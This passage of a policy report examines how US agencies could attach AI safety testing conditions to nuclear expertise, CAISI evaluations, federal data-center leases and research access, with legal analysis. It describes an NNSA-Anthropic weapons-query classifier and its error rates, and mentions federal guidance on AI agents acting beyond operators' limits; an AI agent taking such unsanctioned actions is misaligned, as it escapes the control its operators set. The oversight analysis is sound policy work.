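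In return, the developers reach thousands of scientists who may later recommend their models and whose feedback shows where the models fail. OpenAI points to fusion research, where the laboratories have "world-leading facilities, modeling tools, and data." A company can't easily build these for itself, even with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on data centers.

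## What does the government hold that AI companies cannot buy?

Nuclear weapons secrets are the only government asset that a frontier developer cannot buy or recreate. The government's experts on biological and chemical weapons, its classified networks, its scientific data and its large research instruments are hard to match, but each has substitutes. Developers want the government's weapons experts to tell them whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Those experts test developers' own commercial models, so a condition on their help could cover work that a condition on Lux or a Genesis Mission project would miss.

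### Nuclear weapons secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. A company may hold it only with the government's authorization. As a result, an AI developer's engineers can read their chatbot's answers about bombs but may not know which details a bomb-maker would need.

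Anthropic turned to DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and planned to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. NNSA experts looked for ways to misuse the model, for example to help develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before.

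After a year of testing, the company and the agency built a filter together, with help from the national laboratories. Anthropic described the process in 2025:

1. NNSA compiled a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
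3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. NNSA therefore didn't have to reveal more secrets, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the cycle.

In the test, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts concerned weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 would have been harmless.

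That is a small sample for judging false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would have about a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Weapons conversations are also rare in real use, so even a low error rate could mean that most flagged conversations are harmless.

When Anthropic tried the filter on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations in which people asked about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught test questions from Anthropic's own staff, who didn't know it was running. These results date from 2025, so they don't show how well the filter works with newer models such as Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026.

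A developer could manage without NNSA by blocking almost every question about nuclear weapons. This would turn away some engineering students and historians, but such conversations are rare, so the company would lose little business. NNSA's help lets the company filter more precisely and gives it some assurance that it has blocked the right things. The public benefits more from this help than the company does, which limits what the government can ask for in return.

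### Biological and chemical expertise

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint biology study in 2024. Los Alamos planned to measure how well experts could carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, which had vision and voice features. The participants in the published pilot were beginners and used a different model.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Over three days, each participant had to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin) and prepare a sample for a machine that identifies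 proteins. The researchers chose this task because it is harmless but resembles procedures that an attacker might use.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one on the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Machine confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

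The ChatGPT group did better at every stage, but ten people are too few to show that ChatGPT was the reason. If it made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), is less careful and presents the findings as showing ways that AI can improve beginners' skills.

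The observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, which might slow down an inexperienced attacker, though it would also frustrate students.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical help. Such experiments can take months, and the researchers conclude that developers can't run one for every new model. They recommend a large study to find out where AI helps beginners, followed by a cheaper test based on its findings. If the government wanted biological testing before each release, it would have to require something like that cheaper test.

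Developers can also get biological testing elsewhere. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a laboratory evaluation in which GPT-5 improved a procedure for copying DNA. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This study provides much stronger evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, although answering questions is easier than growing bacteria.

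Much of biology is public knowledge, and a company can hire biologists, but the government knows more about past weapons programs and current threats. Chemistry is similar, except that an international treaty tightly restricts work with nerve agents. A company that wanted to use them to check a model's advice would probably need a government laboratory.

### Cleared staff and classified networks

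The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arranges most of the government's testing of commercial models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them.

CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

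The announcement mentions evaluators from across government but does not name the national laboratories. The laboratories can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. DOE and ten of its laboratories were members when the group began in November 2024. CAISI deals with the companies, and the laboratories can provide knowledge of weapons that CAISI lacks.

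A company can hire people who already hold security clearances, and cloud providers sell services for classified work. Anthropic drew on its partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the NNSA project. But the government decides who gets a clearance and which facilities may handle secrets, so a private testing firm needs government approval to compare a model's answers with classified information.

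The government's capacity to test has weakened, however. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described the center as a small office with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In August, Congress asked why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

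The National Security Agency (NSA) also has a growing role in testing. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, directed the government to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners." *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by early August, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document.

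The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers.

DOE's laboratories could do similar work, but they are less independent of the companies. OpenAI donates to the Genesis Mission, so a laboratory using its credits might hesitate to publish damaging results about OpenAI's models. DOE could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the testers' budget separate and letting another agency decide what to publish.

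### Scientific data and instruments

Much of the government's scientific data is already free, so the government can't make safety tests a condition of access to it. For example, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, which US agencies help fund and anyone can download.

Restricted data offers more leverage. NIH already makes researchers accept privacy terms before they can use some of its genetic data, and it could add a term on the misuse of models. The term would matter most to companies and universities building specialized biology models, because a frontier developer training a general chatbot has a vast amount of other text. The records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests are impossible to replace, but they have no obvious commercial use.

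The largest hyperscalers could afford to build the government's large instruments, but not quickly. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge, which fires neutrons at materials to reveal how their atoms are arranged, cost about $1.4 billion. The four largest hyperscalers together plan to spend that much about every 17 hours in 2026. The machine took roughly seven years to build and needs specialists to run it, so a company that wants results next year has to apply for time on it.

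Light sources do similar work with extremely bright X-rays. Europe and Japan also have light and neutron sources, and companies can buy time on some of them. A developer that needed measurements might accept conditions on how it uses beam time but, as with Lux, probably wouldn't accept conditions on its commercial models.

### What the government could ask for

The case for using these assets as leverage runs as follows:

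1. Developers want government experts to test their models for weapons risks.
2. Only the government can supply some of those tests.
3. The government can therefore ask for something in return, such as testing before release, access to a model without its safeguards, or publication of the results.

There is good evidence that developers want the tests. Five of the largest have signed voluntary agreements. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

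The companies may also have wanted to avoid mandatory reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring reviews before release. The June order kept the reviews voluntary. A company that mainly wanted to prevent regulation would value the agreement more than the test, and might lose interest once the threat had passed.

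The claim that only the government can supply the tests is true for nuclear weapons, where the law gives the government control of the knowledge, but weaker for biology. In cybersecurity, companies employ experienced hackers and can hire private firms, although only the government can test a model against secret methods of attack. The British government's testing body is also much better funded than CAISI.

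Developers already give CAISI much of what the government might ask for, including unreleased models to test, often with the safeguards removed. A formal condition would make this access harder to withdraw, because a developer that stopped sharing its models would lose the government's help. It could also require developers to report accidents.

The government has already written a suitable definition of an accident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes federal guidance from October on incidents in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The guidance also defines near misses. It is voluntary, but a testing agreement could make reporting both mandatory.

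Publication would require a change by the government as well as the companies, because CAISI would first have to start publishing again. If it found that a model gave useful advice on culturing a dangerous virus, it couldn't publish the advice, but it could say which risks it had tested for, whether the model raised concerns and whether the developer had fixed them. The company might not object to such a summary.

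### The cost of refusing to test

The government can't easily carry out a threat to stop testing, because it wants the results too. If NNSA refused to examine a new model because its developer wouldn't publish a report, the developer could release the model anyway. NNSA would then know less about what a would-be bomb-maker could learn from the model, and the public would bear most of the risk. By contrast, when NIH suspends a grant, it usually stops the risky research as well.

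Testers could examine the public version after release, but their findings would come too late to prevent early misuse. If they had to work with the safeguards on, they might also miss what an attacker could get by breaking them.

The government could withhold something less important to safety, such as permission to advertise the test. CAISI would test any willing developer's model, but a developer could describe its model as government-tested only if it let CAISI publish a summary. This wouldn't leave dangerous models untested, and it would stop developers from claiming credit for results they keep secret. It would have little effect on a developer that doesn't care about publicity.

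CAISI could also test the models of more cooperative companies first when it doesn't have enough staff to test everyone's. That could persuade a developer with an approaching launch date to cooperate. But the least cooperative company might have the most dangerous model, and CAISI would have to be willing to test that model first.

A developer can also release a model without any government test. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the June order expressly disclaims any authority to require a license or advance approval for AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether to build the 30 days of government access into their release schedules. Rivals release new models every few weeks, so a month's delay can hurt a developer, and a company that expects a competitor's launch has a clear reason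 to skip the test.

### Why a developer might still agree

A company that skips a government test still has to consider liability, because American courts commonly ask whether a defendant took reasonable care. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would ask why its developer had turned down the government's experts. Their argument would be strongest for nuclear risks, because the company couldn't claim that its own staff were equally qualified. It would still be hard to prove that the test would have found the problem and that the company would have fixed it, so the threat of a lawsuit is only a moderate incentive.

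Reputation gives companies a reason to accept government tests if outsiders can find out who refused. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A signatory that refused government tests would look bad. But the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. CAISI could help by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even if it had to keep the results secret.

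The government is also a customer, and it could refuse to buy models that its experts haven't tested. But its buying power can also work against safety. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian," and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. Anthropic renegotiated its CAISI agreement even though the administration was phasing out government use of its tools, so it evidently had reasons besides government sales for accepting the tests.

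State laws could make a voluntary test binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write safety plans that describe how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't require a government test, but if a company's plan promised one before each release, skipping it would violate the plan and could lead to a civil penalty. The maximum penalty is small for a frontier developer, and the company could avoid the risk by writing a vaguer plan.

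A law requiring outside audits would give the government more leverage, and the FRONTIER Act would impose that requirement nationally if Congress passed it. An auditor checking for nuclear risks would need classified knowledge, so the developer would have to deal with NNSA or someone the government had cleared. The government could then set terms without threatening to leave the public unprotected, because the law would keep the developer from releasing an untested model.

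The current state laws may not last, however. Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state laws without a federal audit requirement, developers would have less reason to accept the government's terms.

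## What happened when safety terms were attached to federal land for data centers?

President Biden made the closest American attempt to put safety conditions on something a frontier developer might want. Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, offered companies federal land for very large AI data centers. In return, they would have had to let the government evaluate the models they trained or ran there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before DOE had invited any bids, so DOE never tested the terms in a lease.

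The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) asked for "frontier AI data centers," which it defined as sites that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model roughly as good as the best of its day. The offer therefore targeted the companies that a condition on Lux or the National AI Research Resource would not reach.

### What leaseholders would have had to accept

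Section 4 told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to write ten kinds of term into the leases. Three of them dealt with the construction schedule, exploring clean energy technologies and buying American-made chips. Under the other seven, a leaseholder would:

- pay every cost, including the government's environmental reviews, new transmission lines, eventual demolition and rent at fair market value
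- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour
- follow federal standards for "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security," which protected model weights as well as buildings and equipment
- sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models"
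- help the government assess, at regular intervals, what the models developed there meant for national security, and offer it access to them on at least market terms
- report who had financed the site and the models, and keep out investors whom the government considered a security risk
- plan to offer computing that it didn't need for frontier training to start-ups and small firms, on terms that didn't favor one customer over another

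The evaluation clause was unusually broad. It covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site," and its purpose was to assess their "national-security or other significant risks." It would have covered even a model that a company trained on its own land and then ran for customers from a federal site. By contrast, the safety review in DOE's Genesis Mission templates covers only what a joint project produces.

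The duty was weak. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no enforceable obligation, and the order didn't require a company to pass a test, fix a problem or delay a release. The lease would have required a company to sign the memorandum, but the order left the two departments to write the wording that would determine whether signing and then refusing to cooperate broke the lease. The departments also had to include each term only where it fitted their legal authority and the public interest, so a Secretary who disliked the clause could have found a reason to drop it.

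The AI Safety Institute would have done the evaluations. It would also have helped choose the security standards, in consultation with Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order gave the Defense Department a year to write stricter rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with "appropriate penalties," and required the Energy Department to impose much the same rules on its own sites. It required no penalties connected with the evaluations, even for a leaseholder that gave the evaluators nothing useful.

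Before construction, bidders would have had to describe the frontier training they planned and how they would control access to the site. The departments would then have considered each bidder's safety and security measures when selecting among the bids. A government that knows two years ahead what a company plans to train has time to prepare tests. CAISI gets less notice than that under its voluntary agreements.

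### The timetable and the revocation

The order set a fast schedule:

1. By February 28, 2025, the Defense and Energy departments would each identify at least three sites, if possible.
2. By March 31 they would invite bids, and bidding would close within 30 days.
3. By June 30 they would announce the winners and publish the framework for leases.
4. By the end of 2025, agencies would aim to have issued the construction permits.
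5. Construction would begin by January 1, 2026, and the data centers would run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

DOE missed the date for inviting bids. Instead, the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) announced 16 possible sites on April 3, and the department asked companies what they would want from them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) kept the target of opening data centers by the end of 2027, but it cited an order that President Trump had signed on January 23 as the policy behind it. The possible lease terms made developers responsible for costs and liabilities and didn't mention model evaluations. The department also asked whether companies could share computing with researchers at DOE or local universities, an idea similar to the plan for spare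 computing but more modest.

President Trump signed the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It revoked Biden's order. It also told DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites for data centers and the Defense Department to lease land on its bases, and it attached no AI safety terms.

Under Biden's order, a company that took a federal site got help with permits and grid connections, and accepted the safety terms as part of the same deal. Trump's order also let developers get much of the help without taking a federal site. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on non-federal land as well, and it promised financial support, such as loans or tax incentives, to data center projects that met its size or spending thresholds.

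### Four sites and one selection

DOE chose four of its 16 sites on July 24, the day after the revocation. All four have a history of nuclear work. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a comparison of the calls for proposals by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the land offered and most of the dates.

| Site | Call for bids | Land on offer |
|---|---|---|
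| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | 44,000 acres prioritized for rapid deployment |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | Over 3,100 acres, of which DOE expects to lease 250 to 450 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | October 31, 2025 | About 785 acres, with room for up to 3 gigawatts of power generation |

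The Idaho call for proposals came out on September 8, almost seven weeks after the revocation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes it as the first under President Trump.

On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, an engineering and government services contractor, for a data center project at Savannah River. Its announcement, *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), describes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation beside it, which would burn natural gas until nuclear reactors could take over. The selection only allows Amentum to negotiate a lease, and the project still needs permits and other federal approvals. The announcement doesn't identify the AI company that would use the computers.

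### What the later terms kept

Of the later documents, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, sets out the lease requirements in the most detail. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the Idaho terms. The table compares both sets of terms with Biden's order.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | DOE's calls for bids |
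|---|---|---|
| Costs | Leaseholder pays all of them, including market rent | Leaseholder pays all of them, and restores the land at the end |
| Electricity | New clean power that matches use hour by hour | New generation of any kind, preferably nuclear or geothermal, which can start after the data center does |
| Site security | Federal standards that also protect model weights | DOE's own security requirements for development and construction |
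| Ownership | Report investors and exclude risky ones | Majority American ownership, disclosure of foreign ties, and reviews for the life of the lease |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None in Oak Ridge's general lease requirements |
| National security | Regular assessments of models, and government access to them | No such duty in Oak Ridge's general lease requirements |
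| Spare computing | Plan to offer it to small firms | Idaho bidders may discuss providing computing |
| Schedule | Full operation by the end of 2027 | 6 to 18 months of development, 1 to 2 years of construction, then 10 or more years of operation |

The terms that protect the government's money and keep out foreign adversaries survived in some form, and MeriTalk reports that DOE also told bidders to comply with cybersecurity rules. The terms about what a model might do largely disappeared. A bidder at Oak Ridge must tell DOE within 15 business days if its foreign ownership changes, and DOE can end the lease over a foreign risk that the company can't reduce. The general requirements contain no comparable terms for a bidder whose model turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

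DOE also changed its criteria for choosing a winner. At Oak Ridge, the return to the government and the bidder's finances matter most, and the project description and project plan matter least. Under Biden's order, the departments would have considered safety measures and plans for training models.

DOE could still put a safety term into a lease. In the Oak Ridge call, it describes its list of requirements as non-exhaustive and reserves the right to add whatever is needed to make a lease comply with its policies. If DOE adopted a policy on evaluating models trained on its land, its negotiators could cite it. Without one, they would have to raise the subject with a company that had no reason to expect it.

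### The size of the offer

The one gigawatt proposed for Savannah River is a lot of power even for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data center, had a capacity of 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 has grown since, but a gigawatt is still more than ten times the combined power draw of the government's three largest supercomputers.

If Amentum's data center held as many chips per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly 120 times as many as Lux. On the assumptions used earlier for Lux, the whole site could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in a little over eight days, and a tenth of the site could do so in less than three months. Almost any frontier model could be trained there, so an evaluation clause could cover the models that matter most.

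The comparison is too favorable to the project, which doesn't exist yet. Under the schedule in DOE's calls, a company that had signed a lease on the day of the selection would open its data center between January 2028 and January 2030. Epoch AI projects that by the start of 2028 Meta's Hyperion will have three times as many H100-equivalents as Amentum's site would have at today's density. A federal site would then be one of several large data centers, and a developer that disliked its terms could go elsewhere.

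### Could a company build elsewhere as fast?

Companies already build on this scale without DOE's land, and the largest private site tripled its computing between late February and mid-November 2026. That year, NNSA got as far as choosing a company to negotiate with at Savannah River. It had invited bids in September 2025 with a deadline in early December, but the call stayed open until January 9, 2026, according to SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a copy of the federal listing, and NNSA took another six months to choose.

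DOE also provides few utilities with the land. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, DOE won't connect a data center at Idaho to its own electricity network, share its water rights or supply a fiber link. Developers must arrange their own grid connection, which Perkins Coie considers the biggest weakness of large new power projects like these.

Some of the sites have histories that might deter developers who want to build quickly. The Oak Ridge offer includes the footprint of K-25, a mile-long wartime uranium plant that has been demolished. The footprint is now in a national historical park. DOE presumes that a data center there would have to convey the scale of the plant to visitors, and that the parties to a preservation agreement would have to accept the design. Groundwater under part of the property is contaminated, and new buildings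 need protection against vapor from the soil.

DOE also cannot easily make up for this with cheap rent. A company that leases federal land below the market rate may find it harder to get a DOE loan, because the law restricts lending when a project also benefits from other federal support. Those loans can cover up to 80 percent of an eligible energy project's costs for as long as 30 years, so many developers would probably prefer the loan to cheaper rent. Biden's order had also required rent at market value. A company that pays full price for land and brings its own power has no obvious reason to accept a safety condition.

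Federal land has advantages that are hard to get elsewhere, most of them legal. Local zoning rules don't apply to the part of the Oak Ridge offer next to the laboratory, so a town council couldn't block a data center there by rezoning. DOE has studied several sites in detail, including one at Idaho where a company planned a nuclear plant. A developer that builds a reactor at Oak Ridge can seek authorization from DOE instead of a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which usually regulates commercial reactors. If DOE's route proves faster, it could be very valuable to a company planning to run data centers on nuclear power in the 2030s, but much less so to one that needs power next year.

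The government could also offer power directly. Oak Ridge's electricity comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, but DOE's call leaves each developer to make its own arrangements with the utility. Land with a guaranteed connection would be much harder to match privately than land alone, though other customers might object if an AI company were connected before them.

Large companies seem at least curious. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle attended an information day for Savannah River, according to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a procurement website's summary of the bid documents. But attending takes almost no effort, and the call for proposals offered Trump's terms, so their attendance is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to Biden's.

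### Can a landlord answer for its tenants' models?

Amentum doesn't train frontier models, so a safety condition in its lease would have no effect unless it also covered the company that rented the computers. In the private sector, too, AI developers often don't own the data centers they use. Oracle leases a data center in Texas and supplies its computing to OpenAI, and Amazon owns the one in Indiana that serves Anthropic. A condition that bound only the owners of those buildings would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

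Biden's order only partly solved this problem. It let one company own a site and another operate it, and it required parties "owning or operating" a frontier data center to sign the agreement on evaluations. The agreement would have covered every model at the site, including a tenant's. But an owner can't hand over a model it doesn't have. An operator can see how much electricity a customer uses and how many chips it has rented, but usually not what its model has learned, and a tenant would insist on keeping its weights private even from the site's owner.

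The practical answer is for the lease to make the owner pass the condition on. Suppose Amentum wanted to rent half its data center to an AI company. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Amentum's lease says that any tenant training or running a frontier model must have a testing agreement with CAISI.
2. Amentum puts the same requirement in its contract with the AI company and asks DOE to approve the sublease.
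3. DOE checks with CAISI that the agreement exists before approving.
4. If the AI company later stops cooperating, CAISI tells DOE, and Amentum must enforce the contract or break its own lease.

Amentum would be responsible for its choice of tenant and its contract, but not for the model's behavior, which it can't control.

DOE already has most of what it would need to require that tenants let the government test their models. The Oak Ridge call forbids subleases without DOE's written approval, which it can withhold for "any justifiable reason." According to Sweetspot's summary of DOE's answers to bidders there, the limits on foreign ownership apply to tenants too. If DOE can ask who owns a tenant, it can ask whether that tenant allows testing. Five of the largest developers already have agreements with CAISI, so the requirement might change little for them at first. A lease condition would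 matter more later, since DOE expects a data center to operate for at least ten years and a company can leave a voluntary agreement at any time.

A tenant could try to avoid the condition by doing the dangerous parts of the work off federal land, since developers can train a model in one place, refine it in another and run it in a third. Biden's order would have covered a model if any of those stages took place at the site, but the government would have had to know where each one happened. It would be simpler to require testing of all the tenant's frontier models, wherever it trained them. The NIH Guidelines take a similar approach to a university's research. A tenant renting a small part of the site would probably refuse such a requirement.

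The penalty is also difficult to use. Under the Oak Ridge terms, a company whose lease ends early must clear the site and restore the land at its own expense, unless the government decides to keep the buildings without paying for them. Losing a 1-gigawatt data center this way would be a disaster for the owner and would hurt tenants who had followed the rules. DOE would hesitate to end a lease over a missed evaluation, especially if its own scientists relied on the site. Oak Ridge hopes the private data center next door could help meet the laboratory's computing needs as early as October 2028.

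Smaller penalties would be more believable. DOE could refuse to approve a new sublease for a developer that had stopped cooperating, without disrupting anyone else's work. Amentum's lease is supposed to come in phases, so NNSA could also release land for each new phase only if tenants in the earlier ones had kept their testing agreements. NNSA would have to write this condition into the lease before signing, while Amentum still needs the land.

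## How far can a condition legally reach, and how easily can it be changed?

Requiring a company to test every AI model it releases as a condition of access would probably be constitutional, but DOE and NSF would probably need Congress to authorize it. Agencies can add narrower terms on their own, though a later administration can remove or reverse them just as easily. In 2026 the Defense Department used its power as a customer to demand that Anthropic drop two safety limits on its models.

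### Three Supreme Court cases

The government doesn't owe anyone a grant or time on a supercomputer, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it can't use such benefits to make people give up a constitutional right.

The first case concerns the link between a condition and the purpose of the money. In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold some highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). According to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to accept it knowingly, and the condition must relate to a national concern, which here was safe travel between states. The government also can't pay a state to do something unconstitutional. Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought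 the link was too loose: the condition also stopped teenagers from drinking when they had no plans to drive.

The Solomon Amendment withholds certain federal funds from a university if any part of it gives military recruiters less access to students than other employers get. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a group of law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members argued that this condition violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make this a condition of funding. The law regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticize the military.

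In the third case, Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on two conditions. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, one barred them from spending the money on promoting prostitution, and the other required them to explicitly oppose it. The groups challenged the second condition and won. Chief Justice Roberts, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2013), distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) summarizes the rule that the government can't make recipients affirm a belief that, by its nature, they can't confine to the funded program.

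### Testing every model a company releases

Suppose a national laboratory gives a frontier developer access to its weapons experts and time on Solstice, the large computer planned for Argonne. In return, the company agrees to test every model it releases, including those it trains on its own machines, for the ability to help with weapons, and to give the results to CAISI.

For the safety review to cover a company's existing models, the agreement would have to say so plainly. DOE's current template leaves this unclear, and a company could argue that it never knowingly accepted such a duty.

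The condition is closely linked to the weapons experts' help, because they would help reduce the same risk that the tests measure. Its link to the computing time is weaker. If the company used Solstice only to study batteries, its lawyers would question whether its chatbot was related to that work. DOE could answer that the company's engineers will apply what they learn to other models, much as the NIH Guidelines cover a university's privately funded work because it shares the same premises. DOE would need some evidence for this, though courts have applied the legal test leniently.

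The company could also argue that the condition is coercive. In South Dakota's case the Court found no coercion, partly because the state risked losing only 5 percent of certain highway funds. A frontier developer would have an even harder time with this argument, since it has far more computing than the government and can therefore refuse the condition.

Free speech is the harder question, and the answer depends on what the company has to do.

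| Duty in the agreement | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Test models from the joint project | *Alliance for Open Society*, on terms that define the program | Valid |
| Test every model and give the results to CAISI | *FAIR*, because testing is conduct | Probably valid if Congress has authorized it |
| Publish the results of every test | Between the two cases | Uncertain, but facts are safer than opinions |
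| Publicly endorse the government's AI safety policy | *Alliance for Open Society* | Invalid |
| Wait for the government's permission before each release | No close match | Uncertain, and much more likely to fail without a statute |

A developer's foreign affiliates may have less protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the same HIV/AIDS groups when they tried to extend their earlier victory to legally separate affiliates abroad.

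### Which statutes would allow it

The Court's reasoning in *FAIR* depended on a statute, and DOE or NSF would also need statutory authority. DOE's founding law allows the Secretary of Energy to make contracts and leases that are necessary or appropriate for the department's work. A 2005 amendment added "other transactions," the form that DOE uses for Genesis Mission awards. These laws give DOE a good basis for testing models that come out of a joint project. Because DOE is also responsible for nuclear weapons, it could reasonably argue for testing whether a partner's other models can help with nuclear weapons, but it would be harder to justify testing whether they can help with hacking.

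The law on CRADAs, the laboratories' joint research agreements, is narrower. It covers "specified research or development efforts" consistent with a laboratory's mission, so a duty to test unrelated products would be hard to include. DOE could partly avoid the problem by making the tests the joint research, with the company supplying its models and the laboratory supplying the experts.

NSF has broad power under its 1950 founding act to arrange the research it considers necessary. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires it to have funding applicants address ethical and societal considerations, which can include foreseeable risks of serious harm. NSF could therefore probably add questions about misuse to NAIRR applications without a new law. It would have a much weaker basis for regulating everything else that an applicant's university does with AI.

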